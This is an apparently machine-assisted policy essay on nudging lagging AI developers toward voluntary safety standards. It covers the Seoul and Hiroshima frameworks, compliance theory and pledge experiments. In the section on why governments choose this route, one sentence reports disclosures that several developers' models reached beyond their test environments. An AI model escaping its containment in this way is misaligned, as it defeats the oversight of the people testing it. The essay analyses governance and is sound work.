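# Moving lagging AI developers toward a shared safety standard without prescriptive rules

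## What the approach is and which developers it is aimed at

Governments and international bodies often try to improve AI developers' safety practices without ordering specific measures. They describe good practice, ask companies to follow it, and make it easy to see which companies have done so. In a typical request from May 2024, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea asked developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, to publish a policy for finding and handling severe risks from those models. The deadline was an AI summit in France in early 2025. Sixteen companies agreed, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

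AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text of the companies' promises. Each signatory would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. But the text contains no penalty for a company that misses the deadline, publishes something with little substance or changes its mind. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, if it publishes its reasons.

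Each company promised to publish a safety policy called a frontier safety framework, and these promises are together known as the Seoul commitments. They are an example of a shared standard, which is a common description of good safety practice that developers in several countries are asked to meet. The alternative is a prescriptive mandate, a binding rule that sets the specific measures a developer must take. A shared standard is easy to run for companies that already want to meet it. It is harder to run for laggards, the developers that have not joined, have joined but not delivered what they promised, or have delivered it and then backed out.

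### Templates, outcomes and comparisons

Governments have three main tools for encouraging lagging developers to meet a shared safety standard without ordering them to. One is the reporting template, in which every developer answers the same questions so that readers can compare the answers. The main example comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. In 2023 the G7 countries produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor who applied it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the resulting questionnaire opened in February 2025.

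The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question, attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every twelve months. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Its staff check that the company comes from an eligible country, that no question is blank and that the links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD may still remove a company from its list if the company is found to have given false information or acted inconsistently with its report.

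Answers to open questions are hard to compare, since one company writes a page where another writes a sentence. The OECD therefore turned many of these questions into tick boxes in the second version of its template, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. For instance, a developer can now tick "internal red teaming" if its own staff attack the model to find weaknesses. Tick boxes make answers easier to compare but lose detail, because the same tick covers two employees working for a week and a large team working for months.

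A template can cover processes, outcomes or both. In process reporting, a developer describes the procedures it has in place. In outcome reporting, the second tool, it reports what happened, such as test results, incidents and harms. The first template, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, includes this process question: "Are steps taken to address reported incidents documented and maintained internally?" A company with good records could truthfully answer yes whether it had forty serious incidents or none. An outcome question that would distinguish these two cases is how many serious incidents occurred last year and how many remain unresolved.

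Nearly all the questions in the 2025 template are about process. Even on test results, the OECD asks only whether the company publishes them. Questions about outcomes also have a weakness, because a developer that hardly monitors its models will find few incidents. A low count may therefore reflect either good safety or poor monitoring. Incident counts are informative only if developers define incidents the same way and look for them with similar effort.

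California law requires a form of outcome reporting. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature. But the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers will learn something about the industry as a whole but not which developers are lagging.

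Peer comparison, the third tool, shows developers or the public how each developer stands against the others. It can be as simple as a list. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, keeps a public index of safety frameworks. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven published company policies and, under a separate heading, seven organisations that had agreed to the Seoul commitments but had no published framework. METR gave no scores and endorsed none of the policies, but wrote that it hoped for more comparison and critique. When the UK government announced the commitments, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

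### From pledge to mandate

The legal pressure behind these tools varies widely. A pure pledge has the least, since the company makes a public promise that nobody has a formal duty to check. The Seoul commitments are close to a pure pledge. The Hiroshima framework has a little more pressure behind it, because a participating company must answer set questions on a schedule and drops off a public list if it stops.

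Another approach is comply or explain, under which a firm may depart from a standard if it discloses this and gives its reasons. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or EU Code, is similar, but the Code is voluntary while the AI Act behind it is binding law. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which, according to the European Commission, reduces their paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and explain how their own measures achieve this. The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that they do so with a gap analysis, which compares their measures with those in the Code. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Commission's AI Office will understand less about what they do.

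Some laws go further but require a firm only to publish its own policy and keep to it. Governor Newsom signed one such law, California's SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the CalMatters bill summary. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, but the state can impose a civil penalty on a developer that breaks its own framework.

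A prescriptive mandate is at the far end of the range of approaches. Such a law might specify the tests every developer must run before release, set the passing score and forbid releasing any model that fails.

The amount of detail the government fixes and the consequences a developer risks by ignoring it both vary along this scale, but they do not always rise together. SB 53 carries penalties and leaves a developer wide choice. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the White House accord of September 2026 creates no new regulatory requirement, even though it specifies organisational details as fine as an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports.

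### Three kinds of laggard, and two reasons for lagging

Publishing a list of broken promises does not put pressure on a developer that never joined the shared standard, because it has made no promises. Such a developer might join if a customer asked for the report, if a regulator put more questions to developers outside the standard, or if it faced regulatory threat, the prospect of binding rules if voluntary action fails.

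Absence from one list is weak evidence of poor practice, though. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting on the 2026 accord but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Yet Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments, and its framework appears in METR's index. The head of the chip maker AMD also attended the meeting, but much of a text about training and deploying frontier models may not apply to AMD. A developer is a laggard relative to a particular standard, and that standard has to fit its business.

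A developer that joined and did not deliver has made a promise, usually with a date. A template and a public comparison should be most useful here, because the gap is easy to show and the company has already conceded that what it promised is worth doing. Vague wording weakens the effect, because if a commitment does not specify what counts as fulfilment, the company can claim that almost any document fulfils it.

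A developer that delivered its policy and then weakened it is harder to catch, because its framework is still on the website and its row in the table is still full. Someone has to keep the old version and compare it with the new one. Under the Seoul text, developers should publish their reasons for a revision, which gives critics something to examine, but the text sets no minimum that the revised policy must meet. A penalty for breaking one's own framework would not be enough by itself, since a developer might rewrite the framework first and then comply with the weaker version. The remedy would have to cover the revision itself, through advance notice, an outside reviewer, or a common minimum.

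Each of these developers may be unwilling or unable to meet the standard, and the remedy depends on which. An unwilling developer could meet the standard but judges the burden too high, so it needs different incentives. An unable developer lacks the staff, the technical method or the cooperation of others. Putting more pressure on such a developer will probably produce a hasty document and little else. The developer needs help, such as a worked example, a simpler form for small firms, or access to outside testers.

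Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, explain that a well-intentioned company can get stuck because some measures work only if suppliers and competitors act too, and a voluntary request is less likely than a law to get a whole market to act. They also found commitments that did not suit the signatory. For example, companies that largely do not develop models had promised to protect model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The sensible remedy in such cases is a better-targeted request.

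A developer may also retreat from a commitment because it is unable to meet it. It may have promised a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build, and admitting this in a revision could be more honest than staying silent. Another developer may weaken the same safeguard because a competitor released its model first. The two revisions can look much alike from outside, just as an empty row in an index looks the same whether the company refused, struggled or did the work privately. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had disclosed, and they acknowledge that a company may keep a commitment without publishing evidence of it. Offering practical help is one way to tell the cases apart, because a developer that turns down the help and still publishes nothing has a weaker claim to be unable.

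### The main instruments

Governments have produced at least seven instruments of this kind since 2023, which differ in subject as well as in force. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 concern usage statistics and testing in under-represented languages. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a critic from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, who complained that the official outcome left out loss of control and national security risks. The instruments also draw on one another. In the second version of the Hiroshima template, the OECD refers to the Seoul thresholds and includes two items from New Delhi, so that a developer could report on all three in one place.

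| Date | Instrument | Who asks | What they ask for | What follows from refusal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | US government | Eight commitments on safety testing, security and public trust | No penalty, and no system for monitoring those who sign | Wang and colleagues |
| 2023 | G7 code of conduct | G7 governments | Eleven actions by developers of advanced AI | No penalty; adoption is voluntary | OECD |
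| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | UK and South Korea | A published frontier safety framework by the French summit | No penalty in the text | AGORA |
| February 2025 | Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD, for the G7 | Yearly answers to a common template | Absence from the public list | OECD |
| July 2025 | EU Code | European Commission | Adherence to the Code as a way to show compliance with the AI Act | The Act still applies; possibly more requests for information | European Commission |
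| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Indian government | Published usage statistics; testing across more languages and cultures | No penalty; the commitments are voluntary | Nolan |
| September 2026 | White House accord | US government | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | No legal penalty; the text mentions possible later laws | Mascellino |

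The column on who asks simplifies what happened. When the White House announced the 2026 accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Companies that help write the request have some influence over how demanding it is.

### Why governments choose this route

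Speed is the plainest reason. Formal European technical standards can take years, whereas the drafters of the EU Code finished in eleven months, according to *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the European technology policy think tank interface. They had to be quick because the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models were due to take effect in August 2025. The 2026 accord also came soon after the disclosures that prompted it, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described models that had reached beyond their test environments. But quick agreements tend to leave difficult questions unresolved. The accord's signatories promised to work with an outside auditor but named neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

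Governments are also unsure what the right rules would be. A law that requires one particular test may be out of date before it takes effect. Under a voluntary standard, companies can try several ways of meeting the same goal, and officials can watch which of them work. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto made a related point when the Seoul commitments came out, saying that government leaders lack the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models. On this view, the reports are partly a way to find out what a later law should contain.

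Voluntary commitments can also reach companies outside a government's jurisdiction. The British government cannot order a company in Beijing or Abu Dhabi to write a safety framework, but companies from both China and the Emirates agreed to do so in Seoul when asked. The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. A treaty with the same membership would have needed the consent of governments that disagree on most other issues.

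Finally, binding rules meet political resistance. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader California safety bill, SB 1047, whose mandates critics had attacked as heavy-handed. One year later the legislature passed the lighter SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Similarly, at the New Delhi summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI, while the United States endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance.

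This last reason fits poorly with the rest of the approach. Several supporters of the Seoul commitments saw them as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them and added that other regulatory measures would have to follow. If companies expect such measures, they have a reason to act early. But if a government has chosen voluntary commitments because it cannot or will not pass a law, companies can see that and have less reason to act early.

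The main objection to the approach is that it binds only companies that are willing to comply. Wang and colleagues note that, without a penalty, a company can stay out, claim to take part while changing nothing, carry out only some of the recommendations, or carry them out in a way that nobody can verify. They add that a public promise may give the impression of significant action when there has been none, which could leave the public worse informed than if the company had said nothing.

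A defender can reply that an unwilling company at least becomes visible, and that this harms the company. Whether the harm is great enough is an empirical question, and selection effects make it hard to answer, since members of a scheme may have differed from non-members before anyone joined. In announcing the Seoul commitments, for example, Britain asked for frameworks from companies "where they have not done so already". OpenAI's representative pointed out the same day that her company had adopted its own framework the year before, so that framework cannot count as an effect of the request. Evidence of an effect would have to come from companies that had no framework in May 2024 and no plans to write one.

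## Theory: why a developer might comply without being ordered to

A company with no safety framework and no plans to write one needs a reason to change its mind. Scholars of international treaties have studied a similar problem, because no world government can force a state to keep its promises. Zaelke and Higdon (2021), in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law*, sort the explanations for compliance into two groups. Under a logic of consequences, a state complies because doing so serves its interests better than refusing. Under a logic of appropriateness, it complies because it accepts the rule as the right way to behave. They argue that using both approaches improves compliance more than using only one.

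### The dispute over treaties

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states tend to keep their agreements, though they doubt that anyone could prove this or its opposite. Iraq, for example, respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate. Their reasons for the assumption are practical. Officials have little time to recalculate every decision, so they normally follow a rule once it exists. States also negotiate the treaties they sign, so the terms suit them to some extent. Finally, officials feel obliged to honour what their government has signed, a motive that laboratory experiments on pledges can test more directly.

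If states mostly want to comply, something other than unwillingness must explain why they often fall short. Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity, and the time that large social and economic changes take. Their clearest example of lack of capacity is reporting under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members had to report how much of these chemicals they consumed each year, but four years later only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the missing reports were from developing countries, which generally couldn't produce the data without technical help, so threatening them would have achieved little.

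Reporting can also put pressure on a state that could comply but doesn't want to. When a state's conduct looks suspicious, other states ask it to explain. If it pleads confusion, they clarify the rule, and if it pleads incapacity, they offer help. Eventually the state has no excuses left and must either comply or openly defy the rule. Chayes and Chayes believe open defiance is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

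One example is a Soviet radar station near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A treaty with the United States required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, but this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government maintained for years that the station tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. The United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome, so argument alone may not have been enough.

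Other cases in the same article involve plainer threats. Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, following years of fruitless appeals. It also accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other treaty members suggested they might not hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes think such measures are suitable for serious violations, not as the normal way to secure compliance.

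In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply that compliance looks good because most agreements ask for little. They compare treaties to school orchestras. A school board member cuts rehearsals by 75 percent and counts no more wrong notes at concerts than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts without considering how difficult the pieces were.

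For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, or how far the treaty requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. They use a model of two countries that each start with a 100 percent tariff. Both gain if both cut, but each does best by keeping its own tariff high while the other cuts. Each must therefore threaten to abandon the cuts for some time if the other cheats. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, a 5 percent cut needs a threat of two periods of punishment, and even permanent punishment can't support a cut of more than 37.19 percent. These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and a 5 percent interest rate, but the general point is that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

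Downs and colleagues then look at real agreements. The SALT II arms treaty let the two superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, close to what they already planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. By contrast, a naval treaty of the 1920s demanded real limits on warships, and its members cheated deliberately. As trade agreements have become steadily deeper, governments have also made retaliation against violators more automatic.

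The history of oil tankers gives some support to both pairs of arguments. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but the rules had little success, and nobody could easily measure the discharges. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive, yet almost every owner installed them. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check for a tank. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Easy inspection and the threat of detention were probably both necessary, because a port can punish only the violations its inspectors can see.

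Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, as with the ballast tank, but the quality of the testing behind it is harder to check, as with the discharge at sea. This suggests that developers will comply more readily with a request to publish than with a request to test thoroughly, even if they promise both in the same document.

The same commitment can also be deeper for one developer than for another. The Seoul commitments required little of OpenAI, which already had a framework, and more of a company that had to hire staff to write one. The promise to withhold a model that is too risky is potentially much deeper than the promise to publish a framework, because keeping it could mean giving up a product while a competitor sells one. By the argument of Downs and colleagues, good compliance with the promise to publish is therefore weak evidence that companies would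 withhold a risky model.

The same disagreement exists in domestic law. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental enforcement in the United States, argues that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions. He would give companies more help and require more disclosure, but in addition to enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Governments can't easily plan such changes, though both sides of the dispute would welcome a cheaper way to test models.

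### When silence counts as bad news

A developer might also report its practices because staying silent would make it look worse than it is. Economists call this argument unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed it for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

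Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each can prove its quality at no cost. If all stay silent, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. Once those developers disclose, the silent ones are all between 0 and 50, so customers assume 25, and those above 25 disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Customers therefore learn the quality of almost every developer, even though no one was ordered to disclose it.

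Now suppose that the burden of disclosing is worth 10 points of quality. Let t be the quality at which a developer is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it gets t − 10. If it stays silent, customers assume its quality is the average of the silent group, which is t/2 because the group runs from 0 to t. Setting t − 10 = t/2 gives t = 20, so the worst fifth of developers stay silent. Halving the burden to 5 points would halve the silent group to a tenth. This is one argument for a short common template, which makes reporting easier and should bring in the better developers among those still silent.

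The result depends on customers being suspicious of silence. Suppose that half of them read silence as average quality, 50, because they don't know that a report exists or don't think about why it is missing. The value of silence becomes half of t/2 plus half of 50, or t/4 + 25. Solving t − 10 = t/4 + 25 gives t ≈ 47, so nearly half of developers stay silent. Even if reporting were free, a third would stay silent. A public list of missing companies, such as METR's, could therefore increase reporting more than a simpler form would, if customers read the list.

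Developers must also know their own quality. Suppose that reporting is free and all customers are suspicious, but a quarter of developers have never tested their models and so have nothing to disclose. Customers can't tell them from developers that are hiding bad results. If the untested developers are average as a group, the worst third of the tested ones now gain by staying silent. Customers then assume a quality of about 33 for any silent developer, so tested developers above that level still disclose. A developer that expects bad results may even prefer not to test. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a similar problem with mandatory disclosure, in which a drug company that must publish all its findings may run fewer studies of side effects.

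Milgrom's version also requires that reporting cost the seller nothing, that the buyer can detect when a seller is withholding something, and that the seller cannot lie. The last condition fits most AI reporting poorly. Because the OECD doesn't verify the answers it publishes, a weak developer could submit a good-looking report instead of staying silent.

Dranove and Jin list several other ways in which unravelling can fail, and some of them apply closely to AI:

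- Disclosure can damage a whole industry. Cigarette makers kept quiet about long-term harm even when their own product was less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. AI developers might likewise avoid publishing incidents that would alarm the public about every model.
- A seller with good results today may fear having to publish worse ones later. A template that requires yearly updates could discourage a developer from submitting its first report.
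- Quality can have several dimensions. If a template covers only some of them, developers may improve those and neglect the rest.
- An outside certifier may have a reason to be generous if the company it assesses also pays its fee.

### What absence costs three kinds of developer

Unravelling explains why a report might pay, but adopting a safety practice usually costs far more than reporting on it. A simple rule puts the pressures together. Let L be the yearly profit a developer loses because customers notice its absence from the standard. Let p be the chance that it faces a legal cost for staying out, and F the size of that cost. Let C be the yearly cost of the practice. The developer complies when:

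L + pF > C

The table applies this rule to an enterprise vendor that sells models to large companies, an advertising-funded firm, and an open-weight developer that lets anyone download its model's weights. All the numbers are invented, and the amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Enterprise vendor | Advertising-funded firm | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | 500 | 2,000 | 50 |
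| Share lost through absence | 4% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Customer loss (L) | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of legal cost (p) | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Legal cost (F) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Expected legal cost (pF) | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cost of the practice (C) | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Result | 25 > 15: complies | 7 < 15: stays out | 3.5 < 20: stays out |

The enterprise vendor complies, and would do so even without a legal threat, because its customers' purchasing departments can ask for a safety report and choose another supplier. The advertising-funded firm has four times as much profit at stake, but few of its users will leave over a missing report, and its advertisers mostly care about its audience. Its strongest incentive to comply is therefore the legal threat, and it would comply if the chance of the legal cost rose from 10 percent to just over 26 percent.

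The open-weight developer earns little from customers who might leave, and its legal exposure is lower in this example because some of its users and competitors are in other countries. The practice also costs it more, because it can't withdraw a downloaded model and so must test what happens when others modify it. The legal risk would need to exceed 38 percent to change its decision. Alternatively, a government could reduce the cost by paying for outside testing or giving the developer suitable test tools.

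These categories are simplified, since one company can sell to businesses, carry advertising and release open weights. The rule also treats a company as a single decision-maker, though its researchers, lawyers and sales staff may want different things. Researchers who threaten to leave could give a company a reason to adopt the standard even if no customer cares. Still, the rule shows why the same public comparison may change one developer's behavior but not another's.

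It also leaves out cheating. Suppose the enterprise vendor claims to follow the practice but doesn't. It saves $15 million and, if it is caught, loses the same $25 million as an absent developer. Honest compliance is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 60 percent. If exposure cost it $75 million because customers punish deception more heavily than absence, a chance above 20 percent would be enough. Better checking and heavier penalties can therefore partly replace each other.

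Someone still has to check whether developers comply. Dai, a political scientist who studies how treaty regimes obtain information about compliance, notes that arrangements vary greatly. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections, but the Seoul commitments have no comparable inspector.

### The threat of law and the steps before it

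The rule treats the chance of a legal cost as fixed, but companies can change it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models companies that improve voluntarily to head off a law. In the model, citizens who want regulation must spend time and money campaigning for it. Companies can do just enough of what the law would have required to make a campaign not worthwhile, so the result is usually weaker than the law. Both sides can still be better off, because they avoid spending time and money on a political fight. The paper also reports that toxic emissions fell more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This is consistent with the model, though residents of those states may have put pressure on companies in other ways too.

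A threat to regulate the whole industry may move most developers to comply voluntarily while giving one of them a reason to lag. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would cost each of five developers $40 million a year and has an even chance of passing, so each faces an expected cost of $20 million. If a voluntary programme costs each developer $15 million and removes the threat, all five gain by joining. But if legislators would be satisfied with four members, the fifth developer can stay out, save $15 million and still avoid the law.

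A threat aimed at non-members avoids this problem. The extra scrutiny that developers may face if they don't sign the EU Code is close to such a threat. A government could also promise to legislate if any large developer stays out, but this would work only if companies believed the promise.

The threat can be more effective if it grows in steps. Ayres and Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), recommend that regulators begin with persuasion and, if a company keeps refusing, move to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the loss of a licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator returns to gentler measures. They picture this as a pyramid because regulators should settle most cases at the bottom. Persuasion works better when everyone knows that severe measures are available, and starting with it avoids turning a company hostile by punishing an honest mistake.

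This approach combines both sides of the treaty dispute. A regulator first offers the clarification and help that Chayes and Chayes favour, then applies the enforcement that Downs and colleagues consider necessary for the remaining cases. Most voluntary AI schemes offer only the bottom of the pyramid. Adding only a very severe penalty at the top wouldn't help much, because a regulator may never dare to use it for a minor breach such as a late report.

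### Clubs and rankings

Some companies adopt standards because membership itself is valuable. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compares voluntary environmental programmes to clubs. Members take on obligations, such as improving their procedures, and gain a reputation that outsiders can't use. One such programme is ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects. A company must pass an outside audit to be certified, so a customer can learn something from the certificate without visiting the factory.

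Clubs have to attract members and stop them from neglecting their duties, and these aims can conflict. An easy standard attracts many companies, but its badge soon means little. Laggards are less likely to do the work a demanding standard requires, even though its badge is more valuable. Outside audits, published results and expulsion help protect the badge's value once companies have joined. Downs and colleagues raise the similar possibility that a smaller group of governments, without likely violators, might agree on a stronger treaty and enforce it better. They don't know whether governments must choose between a strict agreement and a broad one.

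For AI, this choice depends on the purpose of the standard. If customers will pay for a trusted badge, a strict club can reward its members and gradually attract companies that want the same customers. But it can't attract a developer whose customers don't value the badge. If the aim is to prevent a severe accident at any developer, the main concern is the companies outside the club, and improving members' practices won't make those companies safer.

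Rankings can influence some developers that never applied to join any scheme. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) argues that regular public ratings of states create social pressure. Officials dislike a poor rating because it affects how they see themselves and how others see them. Domestic groups can use it in campaigns, and foreign investors or donors may respond to it. Ratings have more effect than a single critical report because they recur and make it easy to compare a state with its neighbours.

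A similar ranking of AI developers could influence recruits, investors, journalists and legislators as well as customers. This matters for the advertising-funded firm in the example, because its researchers might leave even though its users probably won't. The effect depends on which companies a developer compares itself with. One that looks to a few equally poor performers may tolerate a low grade, while one trying to recruit from the top-ranked developer has more reason to care.

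### When a rival stays outside

A holdout can also influence the members. If it gains a lead, they may weaken their own practices to keep up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this race, in which several teams try to be first to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then avoids disaster with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose.

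Teams give up more safety the more they mind losing to each other. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between them. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − D. The follower prefers this to losing whenever s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e. The leader must therefore keep its safety at or below D/e to stay ahead.

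With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2. If its lead is at least 0.5, it can choose full safety. In this model, a distant holdout therefore does little harm, but a close one can make a leader less careful than it would prefer to be. Some leading developers have weakened their pledges, though a revision alone doesn't prove that a rival caused it.

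Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk in the model rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to cut safety. Publishing safety procedures needn't have this effect, but a detailed report on dangerous capabilities may also show competitors how far a developer has advanced. A template could reduce this problem by having developers send such results to a regulator or delay publishing them.

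The race may be less severe in practice, because several AI companies can make money at once, whereas the model has only one winner. The model also leaves out customers who would pay more for a safer product. Chayes and Chayes think people overestimate the danger from free riders, because a group of states that gains enough from a treaty will keep to it even when others don't. But they accept that an agreement may collapse after too many defections, or after one serious violation by a major member. A safety standard may therefore be little affected if a small developer ignores it, but could collapse if a leading one does.

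### Conditions to look for in the evidence

These theories predict that laggards are more likely to move toward the standard under the following conditions. Not every case requires all of them, since strong customer pressure can make up for a weak legal threat.

1. People can see who is silent. There is a list of developers that should have reported, and customers or journalists notice which ones are missing. A list of participants alone should have less effect.
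2. The audience can punish or reward the developer. Enterprise vendors should respond more than firms whose users neither pay nor ask for reports, unless staff, investors or legislators take the customers' place.
3. Someone can verify the claims. Without this, developers should adopt the practices that outsiders can easily see, such as publishing a document, and do less about the quality of their testing.
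4. The developer has the capacity to comply. Clearer instructions, money or technical help should produce results from a developer that is unable, but little change in one that is unwilling.
5. The threat of law is credible and falls on developers that stay out. Compliance should weaken when a law becomes unlikely, especially for commitments that require a developer to give up something valuable.
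6. Few close rivals remain outside. Members should be more likely to delay or weaken costly safeguards when a competitor without them is catching up, and less likely when the holdout is small or far behind.

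## Controlled experiments on pledges, peer comparison and audits

The experiments in this section studied German students, doctors, Californian households and Indian factories, not AI developers. Researchers chose at random who got a review, a peer comparison or an independent auditor. The groups therefore differed only by chance before the treatment, so a large difference afterwards is probably due to the treatment. Random assignment removes the selection effect that makes the Seoul commitments hard to judge.

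A randomized experiment on frontier developers would tell us little. If a government had randomly split the sixteen original Seoul signatories into two groups of eight and offered help to only one, the helped group would have needed at least five more published frameworks than the other for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Companies also watch each other, so a measure aimed at one group would soon affect the other. The evidence therefore has to come from other settings, and its relevance to AI depends on how closely a developer resembles the people and firms in each experiment.

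### Promises that others can grade

*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a simplified version of the Paris climate agreement, under which states set their own targets and then review each other's progress. In the experiment, 195 students played in groups of five. Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Each contributed chip, whatever its colour, paid every player €0.05.

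The game also had a catastrophe that cost every player €20. It was certain if a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50, its probability fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. A group had only 25 black chips, so it couldn't avoid the catastrophe cheaply.

Above the threshold, each additional chip reduced the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a red chip returned €0.45 to the player who gave it up and €2.25 to the whole group. Giving it up helped the group but left the giver worse off, much like when one company pays for a safety measure and others share the benefit.

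Before contributing, the players chose a group target and each pledged a number of chips. Neither was binding, but everyone could see the pledges and the contributions. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded each other from 1, very good, to 6, insufficient. The grades had no effect on anyone's earnings. Barrett (2015), in *Design of a Climate Agreement*, gives the group averages:

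| When players graded each other | Target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Lowest and highest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 84.0 | 74.7 | 58.1 | 35 and 78 |
| After the pledges | 95.2 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 54 and 85 |
| Between two rounds of contributions | 88.2 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 30 and 92 |
| After all contributions | 96.7 | 91.5 | 69.0 | 25 and 95 |

Review raised pledges by 9 to 17 chips but contributions by only 5 to 11. Chance could explain the increases in contributions. Even if review had no effect, a difference as large as the biggest one would appear about 11 times in 100. But each version had only nine or ten groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If review did cause the largest increase, it reduced the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent.

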